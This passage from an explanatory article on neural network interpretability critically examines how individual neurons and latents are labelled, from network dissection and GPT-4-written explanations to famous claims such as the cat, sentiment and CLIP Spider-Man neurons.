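These formulas describe only the strongest 0.5% of a unit's activations. La Rosa and colleagues divided each unit's nonzero activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and searched for a separate three-word formula for each range. Some units became more specific as their activation rose, such as unit 455, which responds to streets in every range but in increasingly particular settings. Unit 368 responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

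The weakest range had by far the highest mean IoU, 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the strongest. Its formulas were typically lists of common colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few recurred across units. When the researchers repeated the search on untrained networks, they got such labels in every range. They therefore treat these labels as defaults that the search returns when activations are effectively random. In the trained ResNet-18, 93% of units had a default label in the weakest range, but none did in the two strongest.

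Meaningless labels can score highly because large masks overlap by chance. If two masks each cover a random half of the pixels, they share a quarter of all pixels and together cover three quarters, which gives an IoU of 0.33. A unit's weak activations cover much of the picture, and so do the common colours. An IoU is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large the masks are and what an untrained network would score.

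La Rosa and colleagues examined 128 units by hand and judged about 85% of them to be polysemantic over the full range of activations. Mu and Andreas had found 31% when looking only at the strongest activations. The figures aren't directly comparable, because La Rosa and colleagues counted a unit as polysemantic unless the labels for all its ranges were related, which is a much stricter test. They also describe their judgements as subjective. They do have evidence that weaker activations matter to the network. Masking one range at a time changed between 9.7% and 13.8% of its predictions, with the smallest effect in the weakest range. Masking only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9%, so the strongest activations have far more influence relative to their number.

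### When a good fit goes with bad answers

Mu and Andreas also applied their method to a language model trained for natural language inference. The model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Here the primitive concepts were simple properties of the sentences, such as whether the hypothesis contains "sleeping", whether the premise contains a noun, or how many words the two share.

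In the image network, neurons whose formulas had a higher IoU tended to be active on examples where the whole model was more accurate, though the correlation was a modest 0.31. In the language model, the correlation was −0.60, so the model tended to be less accurate when neurons with higher-IoU formulas were active.

Their explanation is that these primitives can describe only shortcuts. No short rule about which words appear can determine whether one sentence follows from another, so a neuron that such a rule describes well is probably following a spurious pattern in the training data. One neuron, for example, responds to "nobody" in the hypothesis and pushes the model towards "contradiction". The model correctly labelled the hypothesis "The ladies are cooking" as entailed by a premise about three women preparing a meal. When the researchers changed the hypothesis to "Nobody but the ladies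 are cooking", the correct label became "neither", but the model predicted "contradiction".

This result shows that a good label isn't necessarily a sign of a good model. Whether it is depends on the list of concepts. Broden's objects and scenes are relevant to classifying scenes, but individual words are a poor basis for inference.

The size of the correlation is harder to interpret, because IoU also depends on how often a neuron is active. Among the neurons the paper illustrates, one of the highest scores, 0.586, belongs to a neuron whose function Mu and Andreas call "unclear". Its formula is true when the premise contains a noun and the hypothesis doesn't contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody", which must be the case for nearly every example. A formula that is always true has an IoU equal to the fraction of examples on which the neuron is active. So this neuron may score well only because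 it is active on more than half of the examples.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

More recent methods for language models describe each neuron with several ordinary sentences instead of a formula. PRISM, from *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), collects 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations and sorts them into five groups by similarity. A language model then writes a description of each group. To test a description, a language model writes ten new texts that fit it. The score, called AUC, is the probability that one of these texts activates the neuron more than a random text does, so 0.5 is chance.

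For neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, while an earlier method that writes only one description scored 0.64. But picking the best of five gives PRISM an advantage. When the researchers assigned each neuron five descriptions written for other neurons, the best of those scored 0.65, about the same as the earlier method. PRISM's own five descriptions also averaged 0.65, so the four that weren't the best must have averaged about 0.60. The typical neuron thus has one description that works well and four that are only slightly better than chance, which is weak evidence that it responds to five different things.

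PRISM produces five descriptions for every neuron, so it measures polysemanticity by how different the descriptions are, not by how many there are. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, a neuron's descriptions were often almost as different from each other as descriptions drawn at random. Poor descriptions are the more likely explanation, given their mean score of 0.52, but the neurons could also be highly polysemantic.

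*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of descriptions vary between neurons. One language model drafts explanations from the texts that activate a neuron most, and another splits them into single statements. The method then groups statements with similar wording and repeatedly rewrites one from each group to better predict the neuron's activations. Neurons averaged 2.2 to 5.5 descriptions, depending on the model and layer. Rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by roughly 0.05 to 0.1 compared with the same method without rewriting. This comparison doesn't test whether several descriptions are better than one.

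The count partly reflects how many ways the language model described the same behaviour, because the groups come from the wording of the explanations. For example, neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B gets six descriptions. Three are about the "#" symbol or the start of a comment in code, and two others are about faulty or unfinished code.

The three descriptions of neuron 12085 in the same layer are nested: the word "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for a particular institution, and any town. An earlier single-description method had listed Rolla with Corvallis, Fort Collins, Auburn, Cookeville, Pullman, Stillwater and Orono, and described them as US cities that often appear near a university's name. All eight are university towns, so "college town" may be the simplest label for this neuron. Neither method produced it, although both could use any words.

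## Labels taken from the inputs that activate a unit most

The most common way to name a unit is to run the network on a large collection of inputs, sort them by how strongly they activate the unit, and write down what the first ten or so have in common. This method needs no annotated pixels or list of words. In 2015, Zhou and colleagues turned it into a formal criterion for image networks, counting a unit as an object detector if people gave more than 75% of its top 60 images the same label. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), which studies sparse autoencoders for images, still uses a latent's top images as the basic explanation and tests the effect of adding its lowest-ranked images or edited versions of the top ones.

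Labelling a unit by the inputs that activate it most is a reasonable start, because whatever the unit responds to is likely to be clearest where the response is strongest. But those inputs account for a tiny part of what the unit does. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* measured how much the output of the image network ResNet-50 changed when each neuron was set to zero. On average, the top 15 of 50,000 images accounted for 0.26% of a neuron's total effect, and the top 100 for 1.5%. These are disproportionately large shares for so few images, but over 98% of the effect still comes from images that weren't used to choose the label. Those images can be quite different from the top ones. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals.

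### The Monarch butterfly unit

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) looked beyond the images that activate a unit most. They ran AlexNet on the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that it classifies correctly. For one unit in a late layer, 59 of the top 60 images (98%) showed Monarch butterflies, so the unit easily meets Zhou and colleagues' criterion.

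But the collection contains 1,241 images of Monarch butterflies, so fewer than 5% of them are in the top 60. The rest are spread over the whole range of activations, and 72 don't activate the unit at all. The top 60 images show that a very strong response almost always means a Monarch, but not how the unit responds to most Monarchs.

Lowering the threshold catches more butterflies but also lets in more of the other images. To find the best compromise, Gale and colleagues used informedness, which is the share of butterflies above the threshold minus the share of other images above it. The unit's highest informedness was 0.82. They report that at the threshold giving this value, more than 99% of the images above it were false alarms.

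Most of that figure comes from the rarity of the class. Monarchs make up 0.17% of the images, so a random selection would contain 99.83% false alarms. The paper doesn't give the two shares behind the score of 0.82, but 90% of butterflies and 8% of other images would fit:

| Images selected | Monarchs selected | Other images selected | Share of the selection that isn't Monarchs |
|---|---|---|---|
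| Top 60 | 59 (5%) | 1 | 2% |
| Above a threshold that fits the score of 0.82 | 1,117 (90%) | about 57,600 (8%) | 98% |
| Any activation above zero | 1,169 (94%) | about 124,000 (17%) | 99% |

In a collection with as many Monarchs as other images, the threshold in the middle row would give only 8% false alarms. The reported figure is also slightly too high. At most 94% of Monarchs can be above any threshold greater than zero, so a score of 0.82 allows at most 12% of the other images, which works out at 98.7% false alarms. (The paper's methods section defines the false alarm rate differently, as the share of non-butterflies above the threshold. By that definition, the rate would be 12% or less.)

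The label still fits poorly after correcting for rarity. A strict threshold misses 95% of the Monarchs, and the looser one in the table selects about 50 other images for every Monarch. Another unit, in the next layer, was the best in the network at ranking one class above everything else, but only 8% of Monarchs ranked above every non-Monarch image. Gale and colleagues conclude that such units respond to unknown features that are weakly correlated with a class.

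Gale and colleagues accept that how selective a unit must be to count as an "object detector" is partly a question of terminology. They also cite a study in which removing the most selective units tended to harm recognition of the matching class more than recognition of other classes. A defender of the label could add that a network doesn't need any single unit to be reliable, since later layers combine the evidence from many. With the shares in the middle row, a Monarch is about 11 times as likely as another image to be above the threshold, so a high activation is useful evidence of a Monarch. The butterfly unit may well help AlexNet recognise Monarchs, but its label is a poor guide to when it fires.

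Other ways of matching a unit to an input can produce different labels. One method compares the unit's average activation for a class with its average for everything else. By this measure, one AlexNet unit's best class was "maypole", with an average more than nine times that of the other images, and "chainsaw" scored almost as high. But among the images that activated the unit most strongly, the most common class was "orangutan", at 14%.

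Researchers can also generate an artificial image that activates a unit as strongly as possible. Gale and colleagues showed people such images for units in two hidden layers. For fewer than 5% of the units, at least 80% of viewers saw a familiar object in the images. Even for those units, the object people named matched the class of the photograph that activated the unit most only 34% of the time in one layer and 23% in the other.

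Network dissection scores a label on all its images, so it should be less vulnerable to a misleading top 60. Gale and colleagues took units that it had labelled "bus" and ran them on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed buses. In a GoogLeNet network trained to classify objects, the unit with the highest IoU for "bus" (0.11) had no buses among its top 100 images. The best of that network's 25 bus units had 58. The top-scoring unit's label still had some basis, since buses activated it about three times as strongly as other images on average. One likely explanation for the missing buses is that ImageNet contains something that activates the unit even more and is rare or unlabelled in Broden. The two tests also measure different things, since network dissection compares pixels and Gale and colleagues compared whole images.

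### One BERT neuron with three meanings

The inputs that activate a unit most also depend on which collection of text is searched. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran the language model BERT on 624,712 sentences drawn from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. They represented each sentence by 768 numbers from BERT's final layer and treated each number as a neuron.

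The Quora sentences that activated neuron 221 most asked about the meaning of songs, such as one by Eric Clapton. The top sentences in one of the Wikipedia sets began with a date and described an event, such as an air battle in 1940 or talks about a new football stadium. The top sentences from the novels described people taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Anyone who had looked at only one of these sources would have seen a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

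Bolukbasi and colleagues then had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them which sets were top sentences and which were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences but in only 14% of the random sets, so the top sentences did have things in common. But the patterns changed with the source of the sentences, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources.

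Random directions did just as well as neurons, with patterns in 82% of their sets, though the samples were small (25 sets for neurons and 33 for random directions). But in AlexNet, rotating a layer removed most of its labels. The results may differ because the 768 numbers from BERT are coordinates of its residual stream, where there is less reason to expect the axes to be special.

The researchers found three causes of the illusion. One is that the sources occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction lie in a different region for each source. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's source with high accuracy.

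Another cause is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours and share a topic even if the direction has nothing to do with it. Similarly, the ten northernmost houses in a country may all be in one fishing village without "north" meaning "fishing". The last cause is the annotators. One found a pattern in about half of the directions they saw, while another found an average of 1.6 patterns per direction.

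Some neurons do track the same property across all four sources. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each neuron's activations into five bands and checked whether the frequency of each of 915 common tokens rose or fell steadily from band to band. This happened in all four sources for 1.9% of neuron-token pairs. By chance, it would happen in any one source for 1.7% of pairs, and in all four for almost none. The tokens that most often showed this pattern were words such as "can", "is" and "are". A person reading a neuron's top ten sentences would hardly notice a slight excess of "can", so labelling neurons from their top sentences can miss properties that hold across sources while finding ones that don't.

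### How to tell "pet" from "animal"

Even with a good collection of inputs, a researcher needs some way to score a label. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show how this can go wrong with an imaginary neuron that fires only on pets. The test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron fires on the first three:

| Label | Share of activating images that fit the label | Share of images fitting the label that activate the neuron | IoU |
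|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The usual check is to show people the top inputs and ask whether the label fits, as Bau and colleagues did with their raters. This measures only the first column, where "pet" and "animal" both get a perfect score, and so would "thing". The second column has the opposite problem, because "dog", "cat" and "pet" all score 1. IoU is perfect only for "pet". (The names of these measures can be confusing. Oikarinen and colleagues call the first column "recall", while Gale and colleagues call the same quantity "precision".)

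Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two sanity checks for scoring methods:

- The missing labels test takes a neuron's best label and removes a random half of the inputs it covers, to imitate a label that is too narrow.
- The extra labels test adds random inputs until the label covers twice as many, to imitate a label that is too broad.

A sensible metric should give both altered labels a lower score. A metric passed if its score fell noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in both tests. The tests used real neurons from vision and language models, and simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

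Only five of the 18 metrics passed: IoU, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), ordinary correlation, cosine similarity, and AUPRC, which summarises the trade-off between precision and recall over all thresholds. Scoring only the top inputs failed the extra labels test for every neuron, because the score didn't fall for any of them.

Most of the failures happened because concepts are rare. Suppose a neuron fires on exactly the 10 inputs in 100,000 that contain a concept. If a label covers those 10 inputs and 10 wrong ones, its accuracy is still 99.99%, but its IoU falls from 1 to 0.5.

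Another common approach is to generate new inputs that fit a label and check whether they activate the unit, as PRISM does with texts. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that such tests favour overly narrow labels. If the pets neuron were labelled "dogs", generated pictures of dogs would all activate it, and the test would not reveal that it also fires on cats.

They consider passing both checks necessary but not sufficient. A metric can rank labels sensibly and still be used with too low a cut-off, as when network dissection accepts labels at an IoU of 0.04. They also tested the metrics on neurons whose correct label is known, mostly from the output layers of classifiers, and measured how well each metric ranked correct labels above wrong ones. Correlation did best, with 0.88 out of a perfect 1, and scoring only the top inputs got 0.67. These neurons are easier to label than most, because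 training forces them to match a named class.

Human ratings also favour methods that look beyond the top inputs. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), raters marked which of 90 images contained the labelled concept for each of 200 neurons in two vision models. Of the five labelling methods tested, the best was the one from *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, which fits a weighted sum of concepts to all of a neuron's activations. The paper says that methods focused on the top inputs tend to produce labels that are too specific. This problem arises when the label is chosen, because the most extreme inputs often share details that weaker ones lack, and a person or program naming them tends to include those details. The problem in the pets example arises later, when the label is scored. Scoring only the top inputs favours broad labels because those inputs can't reveal that a label is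 too broad.

### Explanations written by language models

A large model has far too many neurons for people to label by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work with OpenAI's model GPT-4 and applied it to all 307,200 neurons of the smaller GPT-2 XL. Their method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads texts that strongly activate a neuron, along with the activation at each token, and writes a short explanation.
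2. GPT-4 receives only the explanation and some other texts, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
3. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Scoring an explanation by how well it predicts the neuron's activations is a better test than asking whether the label sounds right. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, the "vast majority" of explanations scored badly, though over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8. The summary also notes that an explanation can accurately describe when a neuron fires without explaining what it does. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops could cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it could help count sentences.

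Neurons may be the wrong units to explain. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe an experiment in which Bills and colleagues started from random directions and repeatedly adjusted them to make their explanations score higher. In one layer, the average score was 0.718 for these directions and 0.147 for neurons. The procedure was designed to raise this score, so the gap alone doesn't show that the model uses the new directions.

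The scoring also has a weakness. Neurons fire rarely, so a random sample of texts might contain no activations. Bills and colleagues therefore also calculated scores on samples that were half top texts and half random ones. When Oikarinen and colleagues tested correlation on such samples, it failed the extra labels test.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows with an example how a wrong explanation can score well. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The explanation is scored on ten texts, the five that activate the neuron most and five chosen at random. If "2001" appears in one text in a thousand, the chance that at least one of the five random texts contains it is about 0.5%. So the explanation will almost always get a perfect score, although it is wrong about one of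 its two years.

They then tested 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. For each, a language model wrote sentences containing words or phrases that fit the explanation, and the researchers separately collected sentences that activated the neuron. The neuron fired on 64% of the words and phrases that fit its explanation, and the explanation covered 50% of those that made it fire. The average F1 was 0.56, while explanations paired with random neurons scored 0.

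These labels' failures are easy to recognise when someone looks for them. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A neuron labelled "color-related words" responded to violet and pink but not to magenta.

Bills and colleagues' scores had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so they didn't help identify the better explanations. This is limited evidence against the scores, because all 300 explanations had scored between 0.8 and 1, which left little variation to compare. Huang and colleagues also counted any activation above zero as firing, while the explanations were based on strong activations. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be weak responses that the explanations weren't meant to cover, but a reader who sees only the label "days of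 the week" can't know that it was based on strong activations.

Many explanations were also too vague to test properly. Over 30% of those in the full dataset contain the phrase "related to". Another common form is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's behaviour as their explanations suggest. If some neurons carry the year, for example, then giving them the values they have for "The year after 2000 is" while the model reads "The year after 2023 is" should change its answer to 2001. They ran tests of this kind on tasks such as changing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations did no better than neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activations correlated with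 the relevant words did much better, so the layers did contain neurons that mattered, but the explanations had not identified them.

Researchers now often use the same kind of scoring for the latents of sparse autoencoders. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores are repeatable by scoring latents from two language models while changing one part of the procedure at a time. For Bills and colleagues' type of score on the smaller model, the random choice of example texts accounted for 59% of the variation, and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. For three of the four scoring methods they tested, the ten best latents from one random draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would predict, or less.

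The average score over many latents was much more stable, and rewording an explanation usually made little difference. This suggests that the scores depend on what an explanation means, but a high score for an individual latent may be mostly luck. Someone who picks the best-scoring latents to study is therefore likely to get a different set each time.

Some recent work labels latents more carefully. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a language model writes each explanation from up to ten of the examples that activate the latent most, plus five from each quarter of its nonzero activations. A different language model then tests the explanation on separate texts, including "harder negatives", in which the latent is inactive but a similar one is active. If a dog latent is labelled "animal", the label should fail this test because it also fits texts that activate only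 a cat latent.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask how far a label's score on a sample can be trusted. They treat labelling as machine learning in reverse, because it searches for a human label that matches part of a network rather than a network that matches human labels. Labelling can overfit, as training can. With enough candidate labels, one may fit a small sample well by luck.

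Their main result limits this error. Suppose there are *k* candidate labels, and for each one at least *n* inputs either activate the unit or fit the label. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every label's IoU on the sample is within

r = √(ln(2k/δ) ÷ 2n)

of its true value. The label that wins on the sample can therefore be worse than the best available label by at most 2r.

With Broden's 1,197 words, 95% confidence and 1,000 such inputs, r is about 0.07 and 2r about 0.15. Many network dissection labels have an IoU below 0.1, so a guarantee this loose is almost useless for them. Reducing 2r to 0.01 would take about 215,000 such inputs for each label. These are worst-case limits, and typical errors should be smaller.

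Yan and colleagues also offer a check that works with any labelling method. They resample the images 100 times, label the neuron afresh each time, and collect the most frequent labels until these account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. If one label is enough, the choice doesn't depend much on which images were sampled, but if it takes six, reporting only the most frequent one would be misleading.

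The proof gives a lower limit on the probability that this set contains the right label. It assumes that the right label is among the candidates and beats every other by a fixed margin, and that the 100 runs are independent, although they all resample the same images.

The guarantee applies only to inputs like those in the sample. New samples of Quora questions would probably still give neuron 221 a label about songs, which would be right for Quora questions but wrong for novels.

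Yan and colleagues give an example of the harm such a mistake could do. Suppose a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays has a neuron labelled "lung opacity", but the neuron responds to markings that one hospital puts on its images. If "hospital markings" isn't among the candidate labels, resampling will not find it. If the X-rays in the sample that show lung opacity are exactly the ones from that hospital, the two labels will have the same score however many images there are.

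## Famous claims about single neurons, from the cat neuron to CLIP

Some of the best-known findings about neural networks and brains concern a single neuron with a memorable label. Calling a neuron "the cat neuron" can mean that it responds to cats, that it distinguishes cats from other inputs better than any other neuron in the network, or that the network stores the concept there and would lose it without that neuron. Researchers can test the first claim by showing the network cats and other things, and the second by comparing neurons. To test the third, they have to remove or change the neuron and see what the network can still do.

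### The Jennifer Aniston neuron

The idea of one neuron per concept is known as the "grandmother cell", a name that comes from a joke. According to *The Value of Failure in Science*, the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told students in 1969 about a fictional surgeon who removed the brain cells that held a patient's memory of his mother. The patient still understood what a mother was but had lost all associations with his own, and the surgeon moved on to grandmother cells.

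Neuroscientists have since used the term "grandmother cell" in several senses, and *An extension of the localist representation theory* collects some of them. Gross defines it as a cell that responds only to one specific, complex and meaningful stimulus. Bowers also requires that the cell play no direct part in representing anything else.

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, came closest to finding such cells. They studied eight people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. Each patient saw about 94 pictures in a first session and, in a later one, several views of whatever had produced a response. The electrodes recorded 993 units, each either one neuron or a few that the electrode couldn't separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and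 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object.

One neuron fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and was otherwise nearly silent. It did not respond significantly to any of the other 80 pictures in that session, including those of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt. Another patient had a neuron that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name.

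A third unit responded to the Sydney Opera House, its written name, and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House. The unit's response matched what the patient took the building to be rather than what it was, which is relevant to the difference between detecting and representing. However, the two buildings presumably look alike, since the patient confused them, so visual similarity could also explain the response.

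Quian Quiroga and colleagues explicitly rejected the idea that each of these neurons codes for only one thing, for three reasons. Eight of the 51 units responded to two people or objects. Half-hour sessions could cover only a tiny fraction of possible pictures. Finding any pictures that worked in so short a search also suggests that each cell responds to more than one thing.

A rough calculation shows how strong the third reason is. Of the 343 units that were definitely single neurons, 64 (19%) responded to something. Suppose each neuron responded to exactly one thing, and these things were spread evenly over everything a patient could recognise. Then 19% of the neurons would respond to the 94 pictures only if the patient could recognise about 500 things. People can recognise far more than that, so either these neurons each respond to several things or a disproportionate number of them respond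 to familiar things such as celebrities. The second explanation may be partly right, because the researchers chose some of the pictures after interviewing the patients.

The press coverage was less careful. *Why your brain has a Jennifer Aniston cell* (Gosline, 2005) told *New Scientist* readers who love reruns of Aniston's sitcom *Friends* that they probably have at least one such cell. In the same article, Quian Quiroga used stronger language than in the paper, saying that the Halle Berry neuron was responding to "the concept, the abstract entity" of the actress. But the article also mentions that one patient's Aniston neuron fired for her co-star Lisa Kudrow as well, so "*Friends*" might have been a better label for it than "Jennifer Aniston".

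The study gives good evidence that these neurons respond to particular people across very different pictures. It doesn't show that the brain stores its concept of Aniston in one of them, since nobody removed or silenced the neuron. The paper also notes that people who have lost parts of this brain region on both sides generally still perceive images normally.

### The cat neuron

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, asked whether an artificial network could develop such a neuron from unlabeled images. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and trained a nine-layer network to reconstruct the frames, which took three days on 1,000 machines.

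The researchers then tested every neuron on 37,000 new images, of which 13,026 showed human faces. For each neuron, they tried 20 activation thresholds and kept the one that best separated faces from everything else. They did the same with 10,000 pictures of cat faces and 18,409 other pictures. These were the results:

| Method | Accuracy on human faces | Accuracy on cat faces |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% |
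| Best neuron before training | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Best of 100,000 image patches used as templates | 74.0% | 67.8% |
| Best neuron after training | 81.7% | 74.8% |

(The paper also gives 74.6% for the best cat neuron.)

The cat neuron was therefore wrong about roughly 7,160 images, compared with 10,000 for a rule that never answers "cat". It could reach this accuracy by detecting half of the cats and giving false alarms on 12% of the other pictures. As with the Monarch butterfly unit, most of its detections would then be false alarms if cats were rare. The share would be 96% if only one picture in a hundred showed a cat's face.

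Le and colleagues chose the best neuron and its threshold on the same images they used to report its accuracy, which inflates the result. But the untrained network went through the same selection and reached only 66.0%, so the selection can't explain most of the improvement. There is also good evidence that the face neuron depended on faces in the training data. When the researchers removed every frame in which a face detector found a face and retrained the network, the best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%.

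It's less clear what these neurons detect. The human faces and the other pictures came from different datasets, so differences in framing or style could have helped separate them. The cat pictures came from a dataset of cat heads, so the test can't show how the cat neuron responds to a cat seen from behind.

The paper concludes that the network learned "the concepts of cat faces and human bodies". The claim became broader in public. Markoff's (2012) article in *The New York Times*, *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000*, ran under a picture of a cat that the network "taught itself to recognize". Datamation, a technology news site, repeated a quote in the *Times* from Jeff Dean, one of the researchers: "It basically invented the concept of a cat."

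Datamation also wrote that the system had taught itself to recognise cats and 19,999 other items "with surprising accuracy". The paper reports an accuracy of 15.8% on a test with about 22,000 categories of object. That was a large improvement on the previous best of 9.3%, but the researchers achieved it by training the network further on labelled pictures.

The evidence supports calling the neuron the network's best single predictor of cat faces, at least on these test images. Le and colleagues never removed the neuron, so they had no evidence about where the network stores information about cats.

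### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) reported the first famous neuron in a language model in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained an LSTM, an older design than the transformer, to predict the next byte (usually one character) of 82 million Amazon product reviews. An LSTM reads text from left to right and keeps a running state, which in this network was 4,096 numbers.

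The researchers then trained a simple classifier to judge from the final state whether a review was positive or negative. According to OpenAI, where they worked, the classifier used surprisingly few of the 4,096 neurons, which led them to look more closely. One neuron alone classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 together.

From this small difference, Radford and colleagues inferred that almost everything the model retained about sentiment was in "a single scalar", the value of that one neuron. This doesn't follow, because other neurons could carry the same information, just as any one of ten thermometers in a room gives the temperature almost as well as all ten together.

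Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked what the other neurons contained. They retrained the classifier on different sets of neurons from the same model and measured its accuracy on four collections of reviews:

| Neurons available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.8% | 87.5% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
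| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.5% | 84.5% | 88.3% | 91.5% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.9% | 87.0% | 90.7% | 91.8% |

Removing the neuron made almost no difference. On the Stanford collection, classifiers that used 100 randomly chosen neurons usually did better than the sentiment neuron alone. Donnelly and Roegiest conclude that a meaningful amount of information about sentiment is stored outside that neuron.

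A neuron that performs nearly as well as 100 others is still exceptional. When Donnelly and Roegiest reproduced the model, they again found one strongly predictive neuron, although its sign was reversed, so the original result wasn't a fluke. Radford and colleagues suggest that the design of an LSTM may encourage such neurons, because its gates act on each number separately, much as an activation function does. But the neuron may not be clearly the best single predictor, since Donnelly and Roegiest report that some other neurons rival it when used alone.

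Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron only from the classifier's input, so neither comparison shows what the language model itself does with it. Radford and colleagues intervened on the language model by holding the neuron at +1 or −1 while the model wrote new reviews. The reviews were mostly positive at +1 and mostly negative at −1, though the negative ones sometimes included positive sentences, such as "Great little item." This shows that the neuron influences what the model writes, but not that the model depends on it alone.

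The word "sentiment" also doesn't specify whether the model tracks the opinion of the whole review or just the mood of its latest words. Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" to the end of every test review in the Stanford collection, which reduced the accuracy of the classifier that used all the neurons from 91.8% to 52.2%. Adding "Terrible" instead reduced it to 72.2%. One extra word hardly affected accuracy on the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten reduced it to about 50%. The extra words made little difference when the classifier used the model's average state over the whole review instead of its final state.

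This test doesn't isolate the sentiment neuron, because the classifier used all 4,096 neurons. But Radford and colleagues describe the neuron as a running estimate of the review's local sentiment. That label is more accurate than "the sentiment of the review", and it explains why a neuron that predicts the whole review's sentiment well could still be easy to fool.

### The Spider-Man neuron

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that CLIP, an OpenAI model, has neurons much like the Halle Berry neuron. CLIP has an image network and a language network, trained together to match pictures from the internet with their captions. These neurons are in the image network, so they can respond to a word only when it appears in a picture.

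The most famous of them responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comics and drawings of him, real spiders, and pictures of the word "spider". An older image network had a neuron for human faces that responded to photographs but not significantly to drawings or text. OpenAI announced that the Spider-Man neuron bore a "remarkable resemblance" to the Halle Berry neuron, and The Decoder, a technology news site, presented the discovery as a kind of neuron previously known only from humans. (The paper also credits Quian Quiroga with a remark about "conceptual" information that Gosline's article attributes to another neuroscientist, Charles Connor.)

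Goh and colleagues examined a random sample of 50 neurons from the same layer. They judged 76% to be interpretable and 18% to be polysemantic, and couldn't interpret the other 6%. They based these judgements mainly on what activated each neuron most, so the judgements share the weaknesses of that method.

Goh and colleagues studied a few of CLIP's neurons more thoroughly. For one that responds to Donald Trump, they collected about 650 images from across its full range of activations, and a person who couldn't see the activations sorted the images into categories. More than 90% of the images with the strongest activations were related to Trump. Images with weaker activations included people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. They describe the neuron's responses as a landscape of associations in which Trump is "simply the tallest peak".

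In other cases, a neuron's strongest responses were a poor guide to its weaker ones. The neuron labeled "East Africa" responds most strongly to things like flags and country names. Its medium activations, which are much more common, mostly reflect the ethnicity of the people in the picture. The label is odd even for the strongest responses, because the country name that activates the neuron most is Ghana, which is in West Africa.

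Some neurons respond to things connected only by their spelling. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The link between Spider-Man and real spiders may also come partly from spelling.

The choice of label can also make one association look central and another incidental. OpenAI's announcement mentions a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, while the paper mentions a "terrorism" neuron that responds to the Middle East. If these are the same neuron, the first label suggests that it detects a region and the second that it detects threats, and each makes the other association look like a bias.

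#### What CLIP recognises without a neuron of its own

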